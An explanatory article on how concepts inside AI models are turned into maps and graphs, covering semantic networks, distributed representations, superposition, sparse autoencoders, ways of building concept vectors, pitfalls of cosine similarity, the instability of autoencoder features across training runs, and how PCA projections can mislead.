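# How the concepts inside AI models are drawn as maps and networks

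## What a concept is inside a network, and what the star-like drawing suggests

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses long lists of numbers to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. A network that recognises cats learns to do so from millions or billions of example pictures, not from a written definition, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains for lay readers. What it learns is stored in numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them, so researchers turn the numbers into scatter plots, maps with thousands of dots, and graphs with nodes and lines. Popular drawings often show a star, with a bright node for the concept and lines running out to related ones, so "cat" might sit in the middle of "fur", "whiskers" and "dog".

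A picture of this general kind, by Mark Belan, opens Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ben Brubaker's article on whether separately trained models come to represent the same things in similar ways. The picture's caption is "Do all AI models represent 'cat' in the same way?" A blog post that excerpts the article, (Roughly) Daily's *[They] would think that the truth is nothing but the shadows cast*, describes the illustration as three robotic heads with network patterns and, above them, "a stylized cat made of interconnected lines". Going by that description, the lines form the shape of the cat and don't appear to chart what a model associates with cats.

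Unlike the artwork, Brubaker's text describes a network's representation of a word as a list of numbers, which researchers treat as an arrow in an abstract space. Two representations are similar if their arrows point in similar directions. In a language model, the arrow for "dog" is relatively close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from those for "Platonic" and "molasses". A reader could easily draw this as a star, with "dog" at the centre and lines to the three nearby words, but the lines would be the one thing added to Brubaker's description.

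### One node for each concept

Diagrams of linked ideas are old, but the version closest to the modern star comes from psychology and early artificial intelligence. In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian was trying to write a program that could understand language, and he needed a compact way to store general knowledge. The psychologist Allan Collins thought the program might also explain human memory, and in 1969 the two published experiments on it. *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a Baylor University laboratory chapter for psychology students, describes their model, in which each concept has its own node. Category links, labelled "isa", run from "robin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal", while property links connect "bird" to "wings" and "animal" to "eat". The model stores each fact at the most general node it fits, so flying is stored at "bird" and not repeated at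 "robin". The fact that ostriches cannot fly goes at the "ostrich" node, as an exception. McClelland and Rogers, in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, note that the scheme was attractive because a proposition true of many things often needed storing only once, and the model could generalise immediately.

Each link in this diagram stood for a step in a process. To check "a robin can eat", the model starts at "robin", finds nothing about eating, climbs to "bird", finds nothing there either, and climbs to "animal". Collins and Quillian predicted that people would answer more slowly the more levels they had to climb, and they tested this by timing volunteers as they judged such sentences true or false. Each extra level added about 75 thousandths of a second. But according to Baylor University's chapter, more than twenty years of further research did not establish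 the exact structure of semantic memory or the processes at work in it.

Collins and Loftus (1975) extended Quillian's theory in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*. A search begins at two or more concept nodes, and activation spreads outward from each until the spreads meet. The same mechanism accounts for priming, in which people recognise "nurse" as a word faster when they have just read "doctor". The links still carry labels. In an example from *What Do Cognitive Networks Do?*, a fire engine IS-A vehicle and HAS the colour red. Line length also has a meaning in the 1975 diagram. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Models of Knowledge Representation* notes that the line between "car" and "truck" is shorter than the one between "red" and "sunrises", because thinking of a car leads more readily to thinking of a truck. The star looks like a fragment of such a web, with one node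 and its immediate links.

These models are usually called semantic networks, and in them the diagram itself is the theory. A node represents a concept because the theorist defined it that way, and a link's label gives its meaning.

### A pattern over many units

An artificial neural network also has nodes and connections, so the two kinds of diagram are easy to confuse. Its nodes, however, are neurons, or units, and each neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, the strength that training gave that connection. It then adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word). Collins and Loftus used the same term differently,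 for an excitation that travels between whole concepts.

A designer could give each concept its own neuron. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and granted that it was appealing because the structure of the hardware mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They argued instead for a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

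In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local scheme, the obvious way to store this is to change the connections of the chimpanzee unit, which leaves the gorilla unit unchanged. Extending the lesson to gorillas requires a further process, such as spreading activation. In a distributed scheme, learning slightly alters many of the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network's output for gorillas changes too. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the connections from the units that all the ape patterns share, and the liking for onions becomes tied to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. The concepts "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" are related in this network through the overlap of their patterns, without a line joining them.

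Hinton and colleagues also concluded that an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere, which fits badly with any fixed diagram. Only the connection strengths that can re-create the pattern persist. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the spot that holds a particular one.

Efficiency was the main argument for doing things this way. In a local scheme a new concept needs a spare unit with suitable wiring. Take a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others: the chance that any of them connects to a particular set of six is one in a million. Overlap also buys accuracy. Consider a visual feature with k adjustable properties, such as an edge with its position and orientation, and let each of n units respond to some zone of the possible values. If the zones are small and separate, so that one unit stands for one combination of values, accuracy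 grows only with the kth root of n. If the zones are larger and overlap, a small change in the feature carries it across the borders of many zones, and each crossing alters the pattern. With zones of radius r, the accuracy a then follows

a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

For an edge with six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less precise. The gain disappears if many features are close together, because the units can no longer distinguish the combinations.

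Hinton and colleagues presented distributed representations as one way of implementing a semantic network, not as proof that the semantic network was wrong. They suggested that the higher-level scheme may capture only the coarse features of the underlying processing. They also conceded that a local network with spreading activation is hard to distinguish cleanly from a distributed one, since activating a concept makes many units active in both. The main difference they saw was that the local network has one particular unit that serves as a convenient handle for attaching a name. The bright node of the star is such a handle for the word "cat", but a trained network may have no such unit.

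### Directions and superposition

Geometry lets us describe patterns without tracking every neuron. If a layer has three neurons and their activation for some word is (0.2, 1.5, 0), those numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A layer of several thousand neurons needs a space with several thousand axes, one for each neuron, called its activation space. The activation can also be treated as a vector, an arrow from the zero point with a length and a direction. *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* contrasts vector models with the older diagrams, called semantic networks, in which two concepts such as "snake" and "lizard" are similar if few links separate them. In a vector model, concepts are similar if the distance or angle between their vectors is small.

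A concept is more than one such point, since the word "cat" produces a different activation in each sentence it appears in. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that an activation reaches further along it the more strongly the concept is present. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, spell the assumption out. A network computes many features of its input, each feature has one direction dᵢ, the network represents several features by adding their directions together, and only a few features are present at a time. An activation x then has the form

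x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and most of the fᵢ are zero. The name for the last three assumptions together is the linear representation hypothesis, and a hypothesis it remains: Li and colleagues cite cases in which several directions seem to serve a single feature with more than one dimension.

A space with n axes can hold only n directions at right angles to one another. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could hold no more concepts than it has neurons. Superposition is the proposal that networks exceed this limit by storing concepts along overlapping directions.

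For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). To read how strongly a concept is present, we multiply the activation by the concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. When the first two concepts are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the right concepts appear at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no concept is present. The first neuron takes part in all three concepts, so its value alone cannot identify any of them. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur at once, the same condition Hinton and colleagues had found for their overlapping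 zones. It works much better in high dimensions, where a very large number of directions can be almost perpendicular.

The word "superposition" has a broader sense in philosophy. Van Gelder's thesis *Distributed Representation* identifies superposition, in which many contents are represented over the same space, as the essence of distributed representation in general.

### The sparse autoencoder

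If concepts overlap in this way, inspecting neurons one by one will not separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to recover the directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of coefficients f, one for each direction in a large learned list. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results, plus a constant, to rebuild x. Li and colleagues give the quantity that training reduces, the loss, in this form:

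L = ‖x − Dec(Enc(x))‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty. ‖f‖₀ counts the coefficients that are not zero, and λ is the penalty for each. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use every direction at once without penalty, and a reader would learn very little from the list. With λ very high, the best solution would be to set every coefficient to zero. In between, the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a small number of directions, which favours directions that are useful across many inputs. Training works by small adjustments and cannot directly minimise a count, which changes in jumps, so working SAEs use a smoother penalty or limit the count in some other way. One SAE that Li and colleagues studied, for layer 12 of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2b,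 has about 16,000 directions, of which 41 on average are active at once.

Each direction in the list is an SAE feature. Researchers look at the texts on which it fires and give it a label such as "cat". Features tend to fire in more consistent contexts than neurons do, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs may be finding the variables the network computes with. This is uncertain, partly because people choose the length of the list and the value of λ, and different choices can divide the same activations differently. Li and colleagues also cite work by Bussmann and others, who trained another autoencoder on SAE features and split apparently basic ones into finer components.

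### Where the lines come from

Activation space contains points and directions but no lines connecting them. A trained SAE adds a list of directions without specifying which to join, so anyone who draws a graph of concepts has to supply a rule.

The rule for joining words can create the star. For example, with invented numbers, "dog" might have a similarity of 0.7 to "pet", 0.6 to "bark" and 0.55 to "furry", while those three have similarities between 0.35 and 0.45 to one another. If we join every pair above 0.5, "dog" becomes the centre of a star. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 connects all four words to each other, so the drawing no longer has a centre, even though the vectors haven't changed.

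In pictures of neural networks a line can have any of four meanings:

- It can stand for a network weight, the strength of a connection between two neurons.
- It can stand for similarity, in which case it joins two concepts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction.
- It can stand for firing together, and then it joins two features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text.
- It can stand for causal contribution, running from one feature to another that it helped to activate on a given input, as in an attribution graph.

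Only the weight is part of the network itself, and it is of little direct use for drawing concepts because it connects neurons and serves many patterns at once. Similarity and firing together are easy to confuse, and Li and colleagues measure them separately. For similarity, they compare the directions of two features. For firing together, they count how often both are active within the same block of 256 tokens, which requires running text through the model but no geometry. The two measures could well differ for a pair of synonyms, whose directions might be close even though a writer who uses one seldom needs the other.

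A causal line needs more evidence than either, since two features may fire together only because the same word in the prompt activates both. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a method that uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one number would alter another. Goodfire used the method to find candidate features for causal interventions, and changing features did meaningfully change the model's output.

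Links in the old semantic networks had labels, which plain similarity lines lack. Brubaker lists "pet", "bark" and "furry" among the neighbours of "dog". A pet is a category that dogs belong to, barking is something they do, and being furry is a property they have. A star drawn from similarity connects all three to "dog" with identical lines, where Collins and Quillian would have drawn three different links.

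## Choosing the vectors and measuring how similar they are

To draw a line from "dog" to "pet", researchers first need a concept vector for each word, which is the single vector that represents it in the diagram. A language model contains no ready-made list of these vectors. Researchers obtain them in six common ways, which can produce different vectors for the same concept in the same model.

### Vectors read from activations

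The simplest way is to run the model on a sentence and copy the activation at one token:

v = x(ℓ, t)

where ℓ is the layer and t is the token's position. Researchers usually copy it from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) passes from each layer to the next. The trouble is that the vector belongs to one sentence, because the layers mix in information from the surrounding words.

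A steadier choice is the mean over many occurrences:

v = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Averaging a token's activations over many contexts tends to cancel whatever varies between them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) computes such a mean, or centroid, for each token in the vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) fills a slot in a prompt with different values of one concept, such as the days of the week, and compares the activations. But averaging can mix different meanings of a word. The mean for "bat" blends the animal with the piece of sports equipment and may resemble neither. It also keeps everything the contexts have in common, even if it is unrelated to bats.

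### Vectors that contrast two sets

To isolate the part of an activation that belongs to a concept, we can average over inputs that contain it, average over inputs that don't, and subtract:

v = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

Anything present to the same degree in both sets cancels out, but any other difference between them, such as vocabulary, stays in the vector. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses this formula to find a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The 450 prompts come from a test set designed to limit differences in vocabulary. It pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words occur in both the safe and unsafe prompts. The vector also depends on which concepts are compared. Subtracting "dog" from "cat" removes most of what makes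 a cat an animal, while subtracting "chair" keeps it.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from activations. It computes

score = w · x + b

where w · x is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights w until the scores separate the two sets, and w can then serve as the concept vector. A difference of means is large wherever the two averages are far apart. A probe can give a large weight to a small difference if that difference is reliable, so w may detect a concept very well without pointing in the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

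Probes also pick up wording. When Tsatsos applied the probes to new prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but benign requests as unsafe. If such a probe's vector were drawn as a point on a map and labelled "harmful", the point would partly represent alarming language.

### Vectors taken from trained weights

A sparse autoencoder already contains a list of vectors. If D is the decoder's table of directions, the concept vector is

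v = dᵢ

the direction of feature i. Nobody has to prepare labelled examples, but somebody has to decide which feature is "cat". Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, select features whose automatically written labels are close enough in meaning to the chosen word, so a bad label can put the wrong feature into the picture. There may also be no single right feature. Bhalla and colleagues find that SAEs often divide a continuous concept such as temperature among several features, each responding to part of the range.

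The last source is the unembedding matrix, the table a language model uses to choose its next token. It has one row uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by its final activation h, and a higher product makes that token more probable:

score of t = uₜ · h, and so v = uₜ

This vector needs no prompts and never changes with context. But each token has only one, so both meanings of "bat" share a row. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no row of its own. The row also reflects when the model should produce a word, which may differ from what the model does after reading it.

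### Layer, position and wording

Anyone who reads a vector from activations has to choose a layer. Tsatsos chose one by testing every layer on the training prompts eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. For a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, the selected layer was between 17 and 19 in seven of the eight runs. For a Qwen model with 14 billion, it varied from 27 to 45, even though any two runs shared most of their prompts. The choice of layer can also change the picture. In Google's Gemma-2-2b, Yan and colleagues found that features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in early layers but formed clearer groups in deeper ones.

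The choice of token at which to take an activation matters because a model that generates text reads from left to right. In "the cat that chased the dog", the activation at "cat" contains nothing about the chase, which comes later. Researchers therefore often use activations from the end of a prompt to represent the whole prompt. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses the activation at the final token, and Tsatsos averages the activations at the last eight.

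The prompt template is the fixed text around the concept, together with any markers that a chat model expects. Tsatsos left those markers out so that each model and its successors received exactly the same tokens. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) warns that cosine similarity is sensitive to minor formatting changes in the input. Using one template for every concept keeps differences in format out of the comparison, but it also adds something unrelated to the concepts to every vector.

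### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two end points:

dist(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 but are 5 apart, because one is twice as long as the other. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* prefers angles for this reason. If a vector's direction represents which concept is present and its length represents how strongly, Euclidean distance mixes the two. Activations also grow longer from layer to layer in standard transformers. For vectors of length 1, cosine and Euclidean distance give the same closest pairs, because dist² = 2 − 2cos.

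Neither measure accounts for how often two SAE features fire together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) adds this information by multiplying the cosine by the average product of the two features' strengths over many inputs. Two overlapping features that never fire together then score zero.

### Five concepts, worked through

Suppose we have these five vectors, invented for the purpose, in a space with five axes:

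- animal = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- cat = (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0, 0)
- dog = (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0, 0)
- fish = (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707, 0)
- bird = (0.707, 0, 0, 0, 0.707)

Each vector has length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product u · v. For "animal" and "cat" it is 1 × 0.707 = 0.707. For "cat" and "dog" only the first axis contributes, which gives 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. We can think of the first axis as what all animals share and the others as what is particular to each animal.

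Subtracting the mean of the five vectors, (0.766, 0.141, 0.141, 0.141, 0.141), from each one changes "animal" to (0.234, −0.141, −0.141, −0.141, −0.141) and "cat" to (−0.059, 0.566, −0.141, −0.141, −0.141). Their dot product is now −0.034 and their lengths are 0.367 and 0.619, so their new cosine is about −0.15.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and any of the other four | 0.707 | 0.765 | −0.15 |
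| any two of cat, dog, fish and bird | 0.5 | 1 | −0.30 |

"Animal" is still the closest concept to each of the others, but subtracting the mean has made all the cosines negative. The vectors now add up to zero, so on the whole they have to point away from one another. A negative cosine here therefore doesn't mean that cats are the opposite of dogs. The distances between the vectors don't change, because subtracting the mean shifts them all by the same amount.

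The result also depends on which concepts go into the mean. In this small set, the mean consists mostly of what the animals share, so subtracting it removes most of what they have in common. If we added a thousand words that had nothing in common with these five or with each other, the mean would be close to zero and the cosines would stay near 0.7 and 0.5.

### Why raw cosines are often high

Real activations often behave as if someone had added the same long arrow to all of them. Write each one as x = μ + e, where μ is the common part and e is what is particular to the input. If the particular parts of two inputs are unrelated and equally long, the cosine is roughly

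‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖e‖²)

When the part that all the vectors share is three times as long as the part particular to each input, the vectors for two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 9/10. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares this effect to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars lie in almost the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

The size of the common part varies widely. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small research model, and found that the group centres had an average cosine of 0.362 before subtracting the mean and 0.002 after. In DinoV2, a vision model, the average fell from 0.298 to about zero. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identities, reports much higher similarity. At layer 17, half of all pairs among its 169 vectors had a cosine of about 0.90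 or more, and the least similar pair had 0.73.

The most extreme figures come from Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The average cosine between their final states was 0.9999. When the study instead averaged Mamba's outputs over each sentence's tokens, the average cosine was 0.453, with wide variation. Anyone who mapped the states by raw cosine would conclude that the model can't distinguish these topics, even though its token outputs from the same run differ clearly.

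Vectors taken from weights also have a common part. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), unembedding rows have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports mostly positive cosines between the input vectors of almost every model it covers, with averages of 0.12 for t5-large and 0.32 for roberta-large. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that recent work traces the common shift to a step in Adam, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, so at least one known cause is unrelated to meaning.

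Subtracting the mean usually helps. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares how models associate words in their answers with how their activations arrange the same words. Its regressions explained 50% of the variation on average with raw activations and 59% with centred ones. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the overall correlation used to judge the vectors from 0.185 to 0.301. But among identities of the same type, centring lowered the correlation for all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study's question depended on these comparisons within types, so it kept the raw vectors. Centring could also remove useful information from a picture of closely related concepts, as it did with the five animals.

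Averaging over the tokens of a text makes the common part more prominent, because the particular parts partly cancel and μ doesn't. In Mitra and Kumar (2026), *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, each token's activation is μ plus random noise with spread σ in each of d coordinates. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

1 / √( (1 + σ²d / (m‖μ‖²)) (1 + σ²d / (n‖μ‖²)) )

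The expected cosine similarity rises with the length of either text. For the values used in the test with random vectors (d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1), the formula gives 0.02 for two single tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, even though the vectors have no meaning. A concept represented by long descriptions could therefore look close to everything else and become a false hub.

Mitra and Kumar looked for the effect in four models that write computer code. Other researchers had described these models as treating Python as a kind of centre among programming languages. Differences in program length explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close Python appeared to be to other languages. In one of the models, CodeLlama-7B, length and two other factors together explained 72% of the variation when the measure compared averages of token vectors, and 13% when it compared whole sets of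 them. Mitra and Kumar attribute Python's central position to its short programs. That doesn't follow from their formula, because it gives short texts lower cosines, but the dependence on length is clear from the data.

### Dominant dimensions

Sometimes a few coordinates determine nearly all the cosines. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so each coordinate's contribution is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied about 99% of the average cosine. When they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so which tokens counted as similar had depended almost entirely on that coordinate. Yet when they set coordinates to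 zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed, the coordinates that dominated the cosine weren't the ones that mattered most to the predictions.

Newer models differ widely on this measure. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with very large values, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variation.

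Subtracting the mean deals with a coordinate that is large but nearly constant. It doesn't help if the coordinate also varies a lot, since the variation remains and continues to decide which pairs look close. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

xᵢ′ = (xᵢ − mean of coordinate i) / (standard deviation of coordinate i)

After this step the cosines agreed better with people's judgements of which words are similar. Brzozowski and Chung object that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so rescaling along them favours a coordinate system with no special meaning. They only subtract the mean. Their objection is less convincing for a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B, where at least one axis, with a value of 8,000, is unlike the rest. Neither rescaling nor subtracting the mean removes every irrelevant difference, such as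 word length, which Li and colleagues found to be a major direction in early activations.

### How far SAE features depend on the training run

Another problem with SAE features is that a second training run can produce a different list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights.

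The order of the features in each list is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them first. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature one partner and makes the average cosine between partners as high as possible. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

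Many features without a counterpart in another run still made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would fire. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with longer lists of features.

Another experiment found more agreement between SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's result comes from the test, which ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same partner.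 The features that failed to reappear were mostly rare ones that respond to details such as punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Even after longer training, on ten billion tokens, they still made up about 8% of the features.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Both studies used mainly TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. SAEs with a smoother penalty were more stable in both studies. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, under 1% of the features in these smoother SAEs were unstable, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Brzozowski and Chung note that another group found the opposite ranking, and they do not resolve the disagreement. They reject one proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, whose inventors reported much more stable features. The inventors'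 runs had all started from identical directions. With different starting points, the archetypal SAE converged more slowly than an ordinary TopK SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features differ from run to run but lie in largely the same region of activation space, as if each run had divided that region differently. This suggests that the features aren't simply noise. Bhalla and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a concept such as temperature forms a curve, two SAEs may divide the curve at different points and still reconstruct it equally well.

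By Paulo and Belrose's test, about four in ten typical features from one of the Pythia SAEs would have a counterpart in a second run. A line between two features can reappear only if both features do, and a concept missing from the drawing may be present in another run's list. Comparing layers can't replace comparing runs. Yan and colleagues used the public Gemma Scope SAEs and found that features for Fox News had "wolf" as their nearest neighbour in layer after layer of Gemma-2-2b. But Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, which may account for some of the agreement. It would be safer to train SAEs from several seeds and draw only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features, and after brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the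 original ones.

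## Flattening with principal component analysis

A concept vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which must be reduced to two to draw it on a page. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by projecting the points onto the plane where they are most spread out. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation.

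### The calculation

PCA starts by subtracting the mean of all the vectors from each one. This is the same centring that made the cosines of "animal", "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird" negative. Without it, the first component for those five vectors would account for 67% of the total and show little more than that they point in roughly the same direction.

Next comes the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per coordinate. If x̃ᵢ is the centred vector of concept i and there are n concepts, the table is

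C = (x̃₁x̃₁ᵀ + x̃₂x̃₂ᵀ + … + x̃ₙx̃ₙᵀ) / n

Its entry in row j and column k is the average product of coordinates j and k. From this table we can calculate the variance along any direction w of length 1, which is wᵀCw. The directions with the most variance are eigenvectors of C, meaning that C changes their length without turning them:

C w = λ w

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along w. We sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, keep the first two, and draw each concept at the position (w₁ · x̃, w₂ · x̃). The share of the variance that component k keeps is

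λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

and a careful plot gives this share on each axis. An eigenvector and its opposite are equally valid, so left and right have no meaning in a PCA picture, and a mirror image is the same result.

SOCR, a set of course notes from the University of Michigan, derives the same directions in a second way, by minimising the error in rebuilding the points from their shadows. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) relies on a shortcut. The table of dot products between the n centred points, divided by n, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as C. For the twelve months in a layer of 4,096 neurons, a 12 by 12 table is therefore enough, and there are at most eleven components to find.

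### What the shadow keeps and loses

PCA only subtracts, multiplies by fixed weights and adds when it places points in the picture, so the result is a linear projection, like a shadow. Straight lines stay straight, or shrink to a point if seen end-on. Parallel lines stay parallel, and midpoints stay midpoints. A circle can become an ellipse, or a line segment if seen edge-on.

Flattening with principal component analysis can shrink the distance between two concepts but never increase it. Concepts that are far apart on the page are therefore at least that far apart in activation space, but concepts that are side by side on the page may be far apart along a direction that the picture leaves out.

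For this reason, some researchers use PCA plots only as illustrations and don't take measurements from them. *Representations in Motion* (2026) plots activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PCA, but computes every cosine in the full activation space. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) projects a small network's token vectors onto three components and finds repeated curves. It calls these plots qualitative and bases its claims on a separate analysis of the frequencies in the vectors and on a comparison with random subsets of tokens.

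### Two correct pictures of five concepts

In the five-concept example, "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird" are all at distance 1 from one another, so they form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. "Animal" is offset from them in a fourth dimension, on a line through the tetrahedron's centre.

A tetrahedron has the same variance in every direction, so the first three components tie. We can check one of them by hand. Within the last four axes, the covariance matrix has 0.08 on the diagonal and −0.02 everywhere else. Multiplying it by (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), so the direction from "dog" to "cat" is an eigenvector with λ = 0.1. The other two tied components have the same eigenvalue, and the fourth component's is 0.034. Each tied component keeps 30% of the variance, any two keep 60%, and the fourth keeps 10%.

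The table gives the positions for two choices of the tied components. The first view uses the directions (0, ½, ½, −½, −½) and (0, ½, −½, ½, −½). The second uses (0, 1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 1, −2, 0)/√6.

| Concept | First view | Second view | Fourth component, in neither view |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.37 |
| cat | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.50, 0.29) | −0.09 |
| dog | (0.35, −0.35) | (−0.50, 0.29) | −0.09 |
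| fish | (−0.35, 0.35) | (0, −0.58) | −0.09 |
| bird | (−0.35, −0.35) | (0, 0) | −0.09 |

The first view is a square with "animal" in the middle, and adding lines from "animal" to the four corners would make it a star. "Cat" looks closer to "dog" (0.71) than to "bird" (1), although both distances are actually 1. In the second view, "cat", "dog" and "fish" form a triangle, and "bird" is exactly on top of "animal", even though the two are 0.765 apart in the full space.

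Both are correct PCA pictures. PCA finds the two perpendicular directions that keep the most variance, and when three components tie, every pair of perpendicular directions within their three-dimensional space keeps the same 60%. We can therefore turn the tetrahedron to any angle before projecting it onto two dimensions. A program returns one of these views because of arithmetic details such as rounding, and its output doesn't show that others were just as good.

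"Animal" is in the middle of both views because what distinguishes it from the other four lies entirely along the fourth component. Its position doesn't show that it connects the others. An unrelated word, such as "molasses", would also land in the middle if we gave it an axis of its own and projected it onto the same directions.

Exact ties are rare in real activations, but near ties occur. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) studies small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In one network, the first four components of a group of neurons each explained about 25% of the variance, and together they formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Any flat picture of it discards about half the variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the shape in a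 plot can depend on which components are paired. Plotting the first component of a network's embeddings against the second gave a circle, but plotting the first against the third did not, because those two components came from waves of different frequency.

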